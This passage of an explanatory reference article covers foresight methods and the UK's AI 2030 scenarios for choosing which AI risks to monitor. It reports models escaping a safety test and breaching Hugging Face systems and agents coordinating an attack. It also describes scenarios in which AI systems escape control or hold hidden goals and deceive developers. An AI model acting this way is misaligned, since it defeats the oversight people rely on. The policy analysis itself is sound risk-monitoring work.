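# Using foresight and scenario methods to choose which AI risks to monitor

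## What it means to choose an AI risk to monitor

Governments, AI developers and researchers monitor AI risks to notice harm, or signs that it is approaching, while they can still act. Nobody can monitor every risk, so someone has to decide which ones get staff, data and regular attention. That decision mostly concerns events that have not happened yet. Foresight is organised thinking about several possible futures to inform decisions now. Corporate planners and conservation scientists developed several of its methods before anyone applied them to AI.

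The list to choose from is long. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects 1,725 categories and sub-categories of AI risk from 74 published frameworks, up from about 770 in its first version in August 2024 (MIT AI Risk Repository, *Repository Update*, 2025). The total is higher than the number of separate dangers, because the frameworks overlap and use words differently. For example, "privacy" means a model leaking its training data in one framework and freedom from government surveillance in another. The team also set aside 87 entries that did not describe a risk. Even their condensed version has 24 subdomains, from toxic content to weapons development to the loss of human autonomy.

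How often a risk appears in such a catalogue is a poor guide to whether to monitor it. Only 7% of the frameworks mention risks from several AI systems interacting. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a safety test and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Down To Earth's *Cyber attacks?* reports that about 1,200 AI agents began communicating on a message board and 700 of them coordinated an attack. One incident doesn't settle how high multi-agent risk should rank, but it suggests that the number of frameworks naming a risk mainly reflects what their authors were thinking about.

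Attention is even scarcer than money. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024), in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, estimate that a busy policy-maker can take in perhaps 15 to 20 half-page summaries. The computer scientist Stephen Casper, in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), says that evaluations and reporting by AI companies and government institutes mainly concern biological, chemical and cyber risks. That may well be the right selection, but they could have made a different one.

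### Basic terms

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) defines measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something. A dashboard of numbers that leaves everyone as uncertain as before therefore does not count as measurement. Monitoring means repeating a measurement over time to detect changes. The paper uses face analysis as an example. In 2018 the Gender Shades project tested commercial systems from IBM, Microsoft and others and found that they performed unevenly for people of different genders and skin types. This was a single measurement. A government that continuously ran the same kind of test on the systems on sale would be monitoring them.

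Horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of developments that may matter later, comes earlier. Wintle and colleagues distinguish exploratory scanning, which looks for issues not yet on anybody's list, from issue-centred scanning, which looks for further evidence that a known issue is emerging. Many scans rely on a Delphi study, a survey in rounds in which anonymous experts see each other's answers and reasons and may revise their own. Anonymity lets people change their minds without losing face, but it does not prevent a panel from sharing the same preoccupations. Wintle and colleagues also report from their own exercises that participants who are supposed to look for novel issues drift towards well-known ones.

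A scan often looks for weak signals, which are early, incomplete and ambiguous signs of a possible change. The phrase goes back to the management scholar Igor Ansoff and the oil crisis of the 1970s. In *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals*, Ansoff (1975) pointed out that most of the firms surprised by the crisis had modern forecasting and planning systems, even though people had blamed earlier corporate surprises on a lack of such systems. He described five levels of knowledge about a threat, from a bare sense that something is coming to an understanding of concrete outcomes. The practical question was how much a firm could usefully do at the lower levels.

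Later writers did not agree on what makes a signal weak. Van Veen and Ortt (2021), in *Unifying weak signals definitions to improve construct understanding*, compared 68 definitions and found that the most popular one occurred only five times. They settled on defining weakness by the signal's distance from the observer's frame of reference. One of their examples is Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, who dismissed the first iPhone at its launch as too expensive, unaware of the subscription model that would spread its cost. On this view, the same event can be a weak signal to one person and already familiar to another, so who sits on a scanning panel partly determines what it can detect.

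A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could unfold, not necessarily the most likely way. A forecast is an estimate of how likely something is, usually by some date. "There is a 10% chance of a major terrorist attack aided by AI before 2029" would be a forecast, and what happened by then would be evidence for or against the forecaster's judgement. Casper and colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center instead supposed that such an attack had happened, with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over a billion dollars in damage, and asked what would have led to it, a method they call a pre-mortem. They concluded that the attacker would probably have used either a poorly safeguarded commercial model or an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run. This conclusion helps in deciding what to monitor, however likely or unlikely the attack is.

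To choose futures that differ enough to be worth describing, scenario writers usually start from critical uncertainties, which are factors both highly important to the outcome and highly uncertain. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* reports that the British government used this idea, treating each uncertainty as an axis between two extremes. One axis could be whether the most capable models will be open-weight. Important factors that are nearly certain belong in every scenario, and trivial ones can be left out even if they are uncertain.

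### The order of work

Scanning and scenarios produce concerns. Turning a concern into monitoring takes several more decisions, and their order matters. Whittlestone and Clark, whose larger proposal is that governments should build their own capacity to monitor AI, put careful thought about what needs measuring first, and only then the question of whether suitable tools exist. Spelled out in full, and with an invented financial regulator as the example, the sequence looks like this:

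1. Find concerns. The regulator scans research, news and complaints, and consults people outside its usual circle. Fraudsters who impersonate bank customers with generated video appear on a long list.
2. Select some. The regulator keeps video impersonation and drops most of the rest.
3. State a monitoring aim, which says before any data collection what the regulator will watch and which decision this should inform. Here: find out whether losses from video impersonation are growing, in order to decide whether banks may go on accepting video calls as proof of identity.
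4. Pick indicators. An indicator is an observable quantity or event that someone tracks because it bears on a risk or distinguishes between scenarios. Confirmed losses per quarter would be one. The regulator can also fix a trigger, a level of the indicator at which it will review its plan or act, such as a doubling within a year.
5. Collect the data.
6. Review the results, and also the choice itself. Fraudsters may have moved from video to voice.

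Choosing which risks to monitor mixes two kinds of judgement. Experts can say whether an issue is novel, plausible and likely to pass some threshold by a given year. Deciding which issues matter most, and so deserve action, depends on values, and Wintle and colleagues would leave that to a separate exercise with representatives of government or the organisations concerned. Surveys of worry can blur the two. Maharjan (2025), in a United Nations policy brief, reproduces one in which 348 people from UN networks rated how concerned they were that various AI harms would become substantially worse within 18 months. A high score could reflect a belief that the harm is likely, that it would be severe, or both. It also doesn't show whether anyone is waiting for better information before making a decision.

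Now suppose that the regulator had begun at step 5. It would tend to monitor whatever was easy to count. Data about generated images and video are plentiful. Researchers post their papers openly, so the number of papers is easy to track. Whittlestone and Clark also mention an existing measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard score of how closely a model's images statistically resemble real ones. The regulator could plot both within a week, but the chart would not show whether criminals use these models, whether banks catch them or who loses money. Image quality might even level off while fraud rose sharply, because the tools had become cheap and easy to use. The figures on losses would stay in the banks' own files, probably under inconsistent headings, since nobody had stated an aim that required them.

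Scanning is open to the same bias. Automated tools search the internet quickly and widely, but Wintle and colleagues note that these tools miss material behind paywalls, on internal networks or in commercially sensitive files, and that they rely on keywords, so users must already have some idea of what they are looking for.

A fair objection to insisting on this order is that, as Whittlestone and Clark themselves observe, many developments worth a closer look will be easy to identify only once continuous monitoring is running. A regulator with no data might never have thought of video impersonation. Some broad data collection therefore has to come early, as part of finding concerns, and the review at the end should inform the next round of finding them. But the objection doesn't justify letting whatever data are available determine the aim.

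### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting for harm to appear would give a regulator better information, but the standard argument for starting this work earlier comes from a 1980 book by David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology. He argued that while a technology is young, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its harms to justify the change. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

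*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 it would have been simple to change how cars were designed and used, but nobody could have foreseen the smog or the effects of leaded petrol. Those effects are now well known, but cars are hard to change because cities, industries and habits have grown up around them.

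Collingridge thought that predicting the effects of a new technology was hopeless, although people often cite his dilemma as an argument for foresight. He recommended decisions that are easy to correct, where a mistake can be discovered quickly and with little effort, then undone without much loss. On this view monitoring replaces prediction, and decision-makers should keep searching for errors, keep options open and avoid large, inflexible systems.

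Croy objected that monitoring itself requires some prediction, because it costs money and needs a target. If nobody in 1908 could anticipate that cars would pollute the air, then nobody could have planned to monitor air pollution or estimated what that would cost. A developer that cannot predict at all has no basis for deciding how much to spend on detecting errors, or which errors to look for. The objection seems right, and it is the better reason for putting foresight ahead of monitoring, though the foresight need not be very good. Croy's answer to the problem was that total ignorance is rare and prediction comes in degrees. For example, the consequences of the electric car in 1990 were far easier to foresee than those of the car in 1908. When little is known, Croy would spread effort over several alternatives and concentrate it as predictions begin to succeed. The same policy makes sense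 for choosing which AI risks to monitor.

How much the dilemma hinders regulators depends on the risk. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, compares the dilemma with forty years of experience, mainly of environmental and safety risks, and finds it real but often manageable. Regulators did comparatively well where a new technology caused harm through a familiar mechanism, such as a known pollutant, or where engineers could build precaution into a small number of facilities, as in nuclear power. They struggled with newly identified mechanisms, with risks that depend heavily on how people and politics respond, and with "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", a description that fits general-purpose AI well.

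Some early ignorance is avoidable, though. Whittlestone and Clark point out that the AI technologies affecting society when they wrote had been in research and development for well over a decade. Governments could have tracked progress in synthetic media and computer vision long before these technologies were widely deployed, but they mostly did not.

### Three questions under the name of validation

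After a body has monitored its chosen risks for some years, someone should check whether it chose well. In foresight, validation means checking whether a method identified what later mattered, or improved the decisions people made with it. A method can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

Whether the listed concerns materialised is the easiest question to study, because an old list can be compared with later events. Wintle and colleagues describe one such review of a conservation scan from 2009. However, a list can do well on this test without being useful. A catalogue of 1,725 risks would include many that materialised, but it wouldn't help anyone choose which to monitor. A useful warning can also look like a false alarm if a regulator acts on it and prevents the harm.

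To find out whether the list omitted important concerns, a reviewer needs a second list of what turned out to matter, compiled by people who did not start from the first one. Otherwise, the review can assess only the concerns the scanners thought of. Wintle and colleagues say that research on such missed issues is still needed.

A minister paying for foresight work would presumably ask whether it improved decisions. That is the hardest question to answer, because it requires some idea of what the decision-makers would have done without the foresight. Policies combine advice from many places without attribution, and effects can take years to appear. As far as Wintle and colleagues know, no one has tested how effectively scans inform policy and investment.

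In one case, the link between a signal and a decision is unusually clear. An Australian online scanning system for animal and plant diseases picked up a report of oyster herpes virus at a British farm that had bought used equipment from an infected farm in France. Further searching revealed that businesses closed by the disease were selling their equipment abroad, and the Australian government began to require decontamination of all used aquaculture equipment on arrival. The policy change alone is not enough to establish whether the new rule kept the virus out of any Australian farm.

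## The UK government's AI scenarios for 2030

In 2023, British officials were asking what AI might be like in 2030 and what that would mean for every department from health to defence. Their question was much less specific than the one facing the Australian officials who acted on the oyster virus, who had one disease, one route of entry and one rule to consider. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) set out five scenarios in response. The Office worked quickly to be ready for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In the week before the summit, City AM's *No10* reported one of the warnings, that AI cyberattacks on infrastructure and public services could become "significantly more frequent and severe". The full report came out only in April 2025, and a new set of scenarios, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), replaced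 it in June 2026.

If scenarios differ in known ways, the differences suggest which signs would show where events are heading. Neither report lists risks to monitor, but the Office explained its choices in enough detail for someone else to work out those signs.

### From 27 uncertainties to five scenarios

More than 70 experts from universities, companies and government contributed to the 2023 scenarios through workshops and rounds of review. The Government Office for Science began with 27 uncertainties, such as whether AI systems would learn to improve themselves, whether chips would run short and how much criminals would misuse AI. It grouped these into five critical uncertainties: capability; ownership, access and constraints; safety; the level and distribution of use; and the geopolitical context. It considered four other developments fairly certain and assumed them in every scenario: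 frontier models (the most capable models) would keep improving for some years, a few companies would stay at or near the frontier, AI would make existing harms such as disinformation worse, and machine learning would spread further through online services.

The team then gave each critical uncertainty two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. At the low end of capability, AI systems still only responded to requests, under human oversight. At the high end, an early form of artificial general intelligence (a system at or above human level on most cognitive tasks) set its own goals and acted without human input. The Office called this an "unrealistically binary simplification", but it limited the five uncertainties to 32 possible combinations of outcomes.

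To shorten the list, the team used morphological analysis, a technique for problems with many parts that can't be quantified. The analyst lists the possible outcomes for each part, compares them in pairs, and removes every combination containing an incompatible pair. The five uncertainties, with two outcomes each, form ten pairs, and each pair has four combinations of outcomes to check, or 40 in total. If the experts had decided, for example, that people would never make heavy use of unsafe AI, that judgement would have eliminated 8 of the 32 full combinations, because the other three uncertainties could still go either way (2 × 2 × 2 = 8). The actual exercise eliminated 19 combinations and left 13. The experts voted on these, and the Office chose five that it considered sufficiently diverse and interesting. It wrote a narrative for each and scored it from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on measures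 such as access, where 5 means that powerful models are open to everyone.

| 2023 score | AI Disappoints | AI "Wild West" | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Unpredictable Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Access | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Safety | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

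The five scenarios are not necessarily the experts' best guesses, because the vote was about diversity and interest. The experts had also recorded which outcomes fitted together best, and two of the scenarios depart from those judgments. They thought low capability went most naturally with open access, because independent developers catch up when the leaders stall, and with less safe systems, because many modest models are hard to regulate. AI Disappoints instead combines low capability with more restricted access and safer systems. Unpredictable Advanced AI combines very high capability with open access, although the experts expected high capability to go with control by large companies.

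### The 2026 revision

By 2026 the scenarios needed updating, so the Government Office for Science revised them with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. It kept the existing critical uncertainties and added labour displacement as a sixth, because how widely firms use AI is a separate question from whether people lose their jobs to it. It also moved constraints, such as shortages of chips and data, under capability and changed "safety" to "security". The team rewrote all the narratives and defined the ends of each five-point axis as the lowest and highest plausible outcomes for 2030, so even a 1 on capability means AI substantially more capable than anything available in June 2026. On labour displacement, 1 means that AI mostly helps workers and 5 means that it mostly replaces them.

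| 2026 scenario | Nearest 2023 scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI Disappoints | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | AI "Wild West" | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | (new) | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
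| Take-Off | Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, progress stalls after 2028, and law, public opposition and unreliability hold back the use of AI. Open Frontier has the same slowdown, but open-weight models nearly catch up with the best models, which helps both small firms and criminals. In Augmented Growth, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, yet people stay involved and the economy booms. In Transformation Economy, AI is equally capable, but two American companies own it and unemployment reaches recession levels. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks from 2029, during an arms race, and the leading system has hidden goals that its developers gave it by accident.

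An annex explains the main changes in the scores. Slow Burn fell from 2 to 1 on adoption and rose on access, to 2 according to the annex but 3 according to the narrative. Open Frontier dropped from 3 to 1 on capability to represent a slowdown. Transformation Economy rose from 3 to 5 on adoption, because AI could hardly displace so many workers if few firms used it. Take-Off absorbed most of Unpredictable Advanced AI, and fell from 4 to 1 on security and from 2 to 1 on cooperation. Merging these scenarios left room for Augmented Growth, which the Office added to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. Some smaller changes have no explanation, such as Transformation Economy's move from 4 to 3 on capability.

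The scores in the two tables are hard to compare directly. A capability score of 1 meant a system that waits for requests in the 2023 set, but one that automates many digital tasks in the 2026 set. Criminal misuse also moved from the level of use in 2023 to security in 2026, so even an unchanged security score may reflect different factors.

Merging the two most advanced scenarios also removed the combination of top capability and fairly good safety found in Knife Edge. In the new set, the only scenario with top capability also has the worst security. A department can no longer use the scenarios to think about extremely capable AI that stays under control, and it may start to treat every sign of faster progress as a sign that control is slipping.

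### Questions instead of indicators

The 2026 report contains no indicators and leaves departments to work out their own. The Government Office for Science tells them to ask how they would know which future they were moving towards, and "What would we need to measure and monitor to know this?"

Each narrative in the 2023 set had a short list of "key turning points in 2025", events that would move the world toward that scenario. Anyone could check at the end of the year whether these had happened, and the 2026 report contains some of the evidence. AI Disappoints had an "AI bust" in 2025, with investors pulling out and a brief financial crisis, but outside funding for AI companies rose by more than 200% that year. One turning point for the Wild West was that authoritarian states would market capable, competitively priced AI services around the world. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek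 released a model trained at a fraction of the cost of Western ones, and China went on to lead in open-weight models. A turning point for Knife Edge was a major breakthrough in model architecture. Models started to reason through problems before answering, but this came from a new way of training them, so it is at best a partial match.

Three loose comparisons are not enough to settle which future is coming, but a department could have seen from them that AI Disappoints was already diverging from events. The new narratives have an outlook to 2040 instead of turning points, and their earliest dated events are a market correction and a slowdown in 2028. A department that waited for those would have little time left before 2030.

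### A worked example: AI-enabled cyberattack

The following example, which is this reference's own, traces one harm through all five of the 2026 narratives and then sorts the results. The Government Office for Science describes cyberattacks, or malicious use more generally, in each narrative.

| Scenario | Attackers | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | States and others attack often, with AI's help | Generally keep pace, because AI also finds and fixes flaws |
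| Open Frontier | States and criminals automate campaigns lasting weeks; AI systems that have escaped control sometimes attack too | Generally fall behind; attacks disrupt critical infrastructure |
| Augmented Growth | Malicious use persists | Defensive AI stops most large-scale threats |
| Transformation Economy | Serious incidents persist, with help from open-weight models | Have better safeguards, but AI in payment systems and infrastructure raises the damage from a successful attack |
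| Take-Off | States prepare for cyberwarfare, and the leading AI system could itself attack | Trust a system that is deceiving them |

Malicious use is a problem in every row, including the one with the best security score. The government should therefore monitor the damage from AI-enabled attacks whichever future it expects, for example by counting the days when people cannot use a public service. It seems to have reached a similar view in a different way. IBTimes UK's *UK Warns AI Could Target Water Supplies and Police Systems* reports that the National Risk Register, the official public list of serious risks to the country, gained seven entries in July 2026. They include attacks on water infrastructure, police communications and national data infrastructure, and ministers cited the growing sophistication and availability of AI tools.

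A count of attacks would be a poor guide to which scenario is unfolding, though, because attacks are frequent in several of them. To tell the scenarios apart, an indicator has to take different values in different scenarios. At least three candidates do:

- The delay before an open-weight model matches the best closed one. The Office puts it at about three months now. It is short in Open Frontier and about 18 months in Transformation Economy, and in Take-Off developers have stopped releasing such models altogether.
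- Whether defenders repair newly found flaws before attackers exploit them. They mostly do in Slow Burn and mostly don't in Open Frontier.
- Whether developers can verify an AI system's reasoning. They partly can in Augmented Growth and cannot in Take-Off.

Someone who watched only the number of incidents could mistake the worst scenario, Take-Off, for the best one, Augmented Growth. Augmented Growth has few serious incidents because the systems are mostly safe. In Take-Off, the incidents look isolated and the fixes appear to work because the leading system conceals what it is doing.

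The delay before open-weight models catch up matters most for practical decisions. For example, a department that pays benefits might have to decide whether to take its old computer systems offline before the replacements are ready. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the AI Security Institute's hardest hacking test in 5 hours and 18 minutes, for about $50. The institute's own report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), adds that nobody was defending the network and that a setup error gave the models extra access. The institute tested a version without the public model's safeguards, but criminals can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If open-weight models are three months behind, criminals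 could have an equally capable one in about February 2027. If they are 18 months behind, the department has until about May 2028.

The department could therefore decide in advance to start disconnecting old systems once a model passes the institute's hardest test while the delay is under six months. On the figures from late 2026, it should already be disconnecting them. However, the three-month figure describes general ability, and the delay for hacking may differ.

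In late November 2026, according to TRT Haber, a large AI-assisted attack hit the Department for Work and Pensions, and on the fifth day millions of benefit claimants still could not use many of its online services. Long outages like this belong in the first kind of monitoring, which is worth doing in any scenario. Working out which scenario the attack pointed to would require knowing what sort of model the attackers used and whether the flaw was already known. The government had not yet disclosed who was behind it. For such details to serve as an indicator, investigators would have to record and share them, and departments would have to arrange this before the next attack.

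### What the scenarios leave out

Readers can't score the UK scenarios as forecasts because the Government Office for Science did not assess how likely they are. It also expects the real future to mix elements of all five and perhaps move from one to another, so hardly any single event would be evidence against the set. AI 2027 is much easier to mark right or wrong because it is a single detailed scenario with dated claims.

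The Office gives no likelihoods because it holds that deep uncertainty, unlike risk, cannot be resolved by collecting more data or calculating probabilities. If that were strictly true, asking departments what they should measure would make little sense. The two positions are consistent only if data that cannot resolve the uncertainty today can reduce it later, which seems right. Departments also still have to weigh the scenarios without likelihoods. A department with ten analysts has to divide their time between the scenarios, and even an equal split is a judgement about what matters.

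Both sets of scenarios leave out any new UK government policy. This makes sense for stress-testing, in which officials run a proposed policy through each scenario to see where it fails, because they could not test a policy that the scenario already included. But it makes monitoring results harder to interpret, because the government may well act. In its 2023 set, the Government Office for Science considered it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. If successful attacks on public services became less common, the world might have become safer, as in Augmented Growth, or departments might have disconnected their old systems. Analysts would need a record of what the government did alongside the figures to tell which.

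The Office also chose the scenarios to be uncomfortable, and in 2023 it excluded any that were largely benign. When a harm appears in all five, this partly reflects how the team picked them and doesn't measure how probable the harm is. Such a harm is still a good candidate for monitoring, because the case for monitoring it doesn't depend on guessing which scenario is right.

Social effects get less attention than technology, work and international politics. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that none of the six uncertainties focuses on them, and suggests that departments look further into loneliness, inequality, job quality and education. This gap can mislead anyone deriving indicators in the way shown above. For example, young people's dependence on AI companions appears in Slow Burn and Take-Off, which are at opposite ends of the capability scale, but in none of the three narratives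 between them. Lack of space is a far more likely reason for the omission than a real difference between the scenarios, since the Office warns that points made in one narrative may apply to all of them. An analyst who sorted the narratives' contents mechanically would still class this dependence as something that distinguishes scenarios. Before using a difference between scenarios as an indicator, an analyst should check that the narratives actually disagree and that the subject isn't just missing from one of them.

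Members of the public had raised the subject three years earlier. For the 2023 scenarios, the consultancy Thinks ran workshops in three places with 32 people, who each attended twice. They listed the loss of social connections among the main risks, along with unemployment, unfair sharing of the gains and more sophisticated crime. The Government Office for Science notes that the exercise was small and hurried, and that participants were reacting to scenarios written to highlight problems. Even so, they raised a concern that the expert-led framework had no axis for.

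The scenarios also omit the combination of high capability and low adoption. The 2026 team generally assumed that more capable AI would be used more, though it recognised that law, culture or cost could get in the way. The combination deserves more than a caveat, because by the report's own figures only about one in four firms used AI in 2026, and in those firms fewer than a third of employees did.

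### When events leave the range

Scenarios without likelihoods can still fail in one way that anyone can check: the world can move outside the range they cover.

The 2023 scenario with the least capable AI, AI Disappoints, was soon out of date. It described AI systems in 2030 that struggled with multi-step tasks and usually needed close supervision. The Government Office for Science cites measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, of how long a software task can be, in human working time, before frontier models fail about half the time. That length rose from four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The results cover software and a 50% success rate, so they do not show equal independence in other work, but they are hard to reconcile with AI that cannot manage several steps in a row. The Office drew the same conclusion and rewrote the scenario.

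In the new set, AI with the lowest capability score can support scientific discoveries by 2030 but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs". That was out of date four months later. On 16 October 2026, an internal model at the AI developer Anthropic found the core of a new algorithm with no human input, as Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). 3-SAT is a basic problem in logic, and the algorithm refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the size of the problem. OpenAI released a separate AI refutation with a machine-checked proof on 26 October, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Many results showing that other problems are hard had assumed the hypothesis or a stronger version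 of it, and they lose that support. Anthropic's result counts even though the model was internal, because the capability axis concerns the most capable systems, not the most widely used ones.

One algorithm does not refute the other parts of the lowest score, which describe AI that lacks full reliability, struggles with long open-ended tasks and cannot keep learning once in use. This is a better defence of the range than the argument that the algorithm was in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and that the Office expected AI to beat experts in such fields even in a slowdown. That argument is partly fair, but the fields the Office named for the slowdown are software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation. It added mathematics only in the middle trajectory, which Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy share.

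So the sentence about breakthroughs is wrong, and the score as defined no longer describes a possible 2030 unless AI loses an ability it already has. The Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios are both based on that score and need new capability sections. Their other parts can stay, because firms might still adopt AI slowly and open-weight models might still catch up. The top of the range has also moved. In 2023 an AI that repeatedly improved itself was a "wildcard", possible but unlikely by 2030, but in 2026 rapid self-improvement became part of the Take-Off scenario.

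The institute's hacking test became outdated in the same way. Staff had planned to use it for several months, but TRT Haber quotes the institute's head, Henry de Zoete, as saying that models beat it on their first try. A test that every new model passes can no longer show whether the next one is more dangerous. The National Cyber Security Centre advised that any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date.

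Periodic revision is too slow for this. More than two years passed between the first scenarios and the second, and AI then overtook the lower end of the second set within four months. It would be easier to treat the limits in each scenario as triggers for revision. The team could list what AI is supposed to be unable to do by 2030, assign someone to watch for it, and revise the scenario when it happens.

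### How departments have used them

The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government have used the 2023 scenarios to stress-test policies and that the scenarios remain in regular demand. It gives no figures and names no policy that changed as a result. Thirteen government bodies took part in the workshops for the 2026 set, including the Treasury, the Home Office and the Ministry of Defence. The Department for Work and Pensions is not listed for either set, which is surprising given how much the scenarios deal with unemployment. It may still have used the finished reports.

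The one detailed account comes from the Department of Health and Social Care. Its officials assumed that AI would be highly capable, because they mainly wanted to know how the health system would deploy, govern and benefit from it. They dropped the two slowdown scenarios and kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. They also interpreted the remaining uncertainties in terms of health care, so "global cooperation" came to include whether Britain builds its own AI or buys it. Then they examined how each scenario would affect patients, staff, equity and the health and care systems, and interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector.

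The Office attached no likelihoods to its scenarios, but the department in effect assigned its own when it set aside the slowdown scenarios. After October 2026, that decision looks good for capability. It was riskier for adoption, because Slow Burn was the only scenario in which organisations make little use of AI, and hospitals could well be among those organisations.

The department described its interviews, in which experts checked whether the scenarios were credible and complete, as validation. Such checks can catch obvious mistakes early but cannot show that the scenarios improved a decision. The case study describes a tool for finding weak points in the department's strategies but does not mention any strategy that the department later changed.

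## Listing and ranking AI risks with experts and AI agents

The British scenarios carry no likelihoods, so they are little help to a department choosing which few risks to monitor. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts for numerical estimates of how much harm each of 24 kinds of AI risk would probably cause over five years. The experts could rate only the risks they were given, so someone has to list the risks first. Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, tested whether AI agents could help draw up such a list. The agents were language models playing assigned roles, and people judged the risks the agents generated.

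Severity is a good reason to keep a risk under consideration, but some severe risks are poorly suited to monitoring, so a severity ranking alone is not enough to choose which risks to monitor.

### The panel and its three rounds

The 24 risks are the subdomains of the AI Risk Repository, which some of the same researchers compiled. Panel members needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. The team invited 826 people directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. The other panel members came through a public sign-up form or professional networks. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web page by MIT FutureTech, which led the study, mentions staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, national policymakers, and risk managers from banks and other large companies.

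Among survey respondents who named an employer, 45% worked at universities, 24% at other research organisations and 5% in government. Nine people worked at frontier AI companies. Of those who gave a region, 79% were in North America or Europe, and two people were in Africa. Saeri and colleagues point out that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried about it than other experts are.

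The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. After each of the first two rounds, the experts saw charts of everyone's ratings and the comments explaining them, with summaries written by a language model. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

Saeri and colleagues do not report how far the ratings moved between rounds, so it is hard to tell what the Delphi procedure added to an ordinary survey. The later questionnaires came with each expert's previous answers filled in, so an unchanged rating could mean that the expert had reconsidered and held firm or had just clicked through. In written comments, one expert raised their rating of governments' responsibility for AI that works worse for some groups, and another decided they had underestimated developers' exposure to lawsuits over misinformation. A third wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating".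 All three comments concern who is vulnerable or responsible, not how severe the harm would be.

Experts rated severity only for the risks they said they knew about. Of them, 120 claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities, 68 in competition between developers and only 34 in environmental harm. Severity ratings for two risks may therefore differ partly because different groups of experts rated them.

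### The severity scale

Each expert distributed 100 points across five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was between 2025 and 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments keep up their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The team deliberately kept the second description short, so experts may have imagined different policies.

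The scale covers ten areas of harm, including infrastructure, civil rights, democracy and privacy. Two of them give an idea of the steps:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
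| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more |

If a risk could cause several types of harm, the experts had to use the highest level that applied, according to MIT FutureTech. A wave of fraud that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count as catastrophic, as would a pandemic that killed two million people. The financial column has a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion because the team raised the catastrophic threshold after a pilot but left the level below unchanged. The threshold had been $10 billion in the pilot, but some risks already cause more damage than that every year.

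To rank the risks, the researchers turned each distribution into an average. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an expert assigns 20% to negligible harm, 30% to minor, 30% to substantial, 15% to severe and 5% to catastrophic. With these levels numbered from 1 to 5, multiplying each percentage by its level and adding the results gives an expected severity of 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.25 = 2.55.

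This average gives the same score, 3, to a risk that is certain to cause substantial harm and to one with an even chance of negligible or catastrophic harm. Most people who choose risks to monitor would treat those two very differently. The average also counts every step on the scale as equal, although the step from 3 to 4 can mean going from dozens of deaths to hundreds of thousands. It is safer to look at the average together with the probability of catastrophe.

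### The top five and their order

These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual. The last column shows the experts' average probability of catastrophic harm by 2030, with a 95% confidence interval.

| Risk | What it covers | Average severity | Catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | AI with abilities that could cause mass harm, such as deception, weapons design or copying itself | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) |
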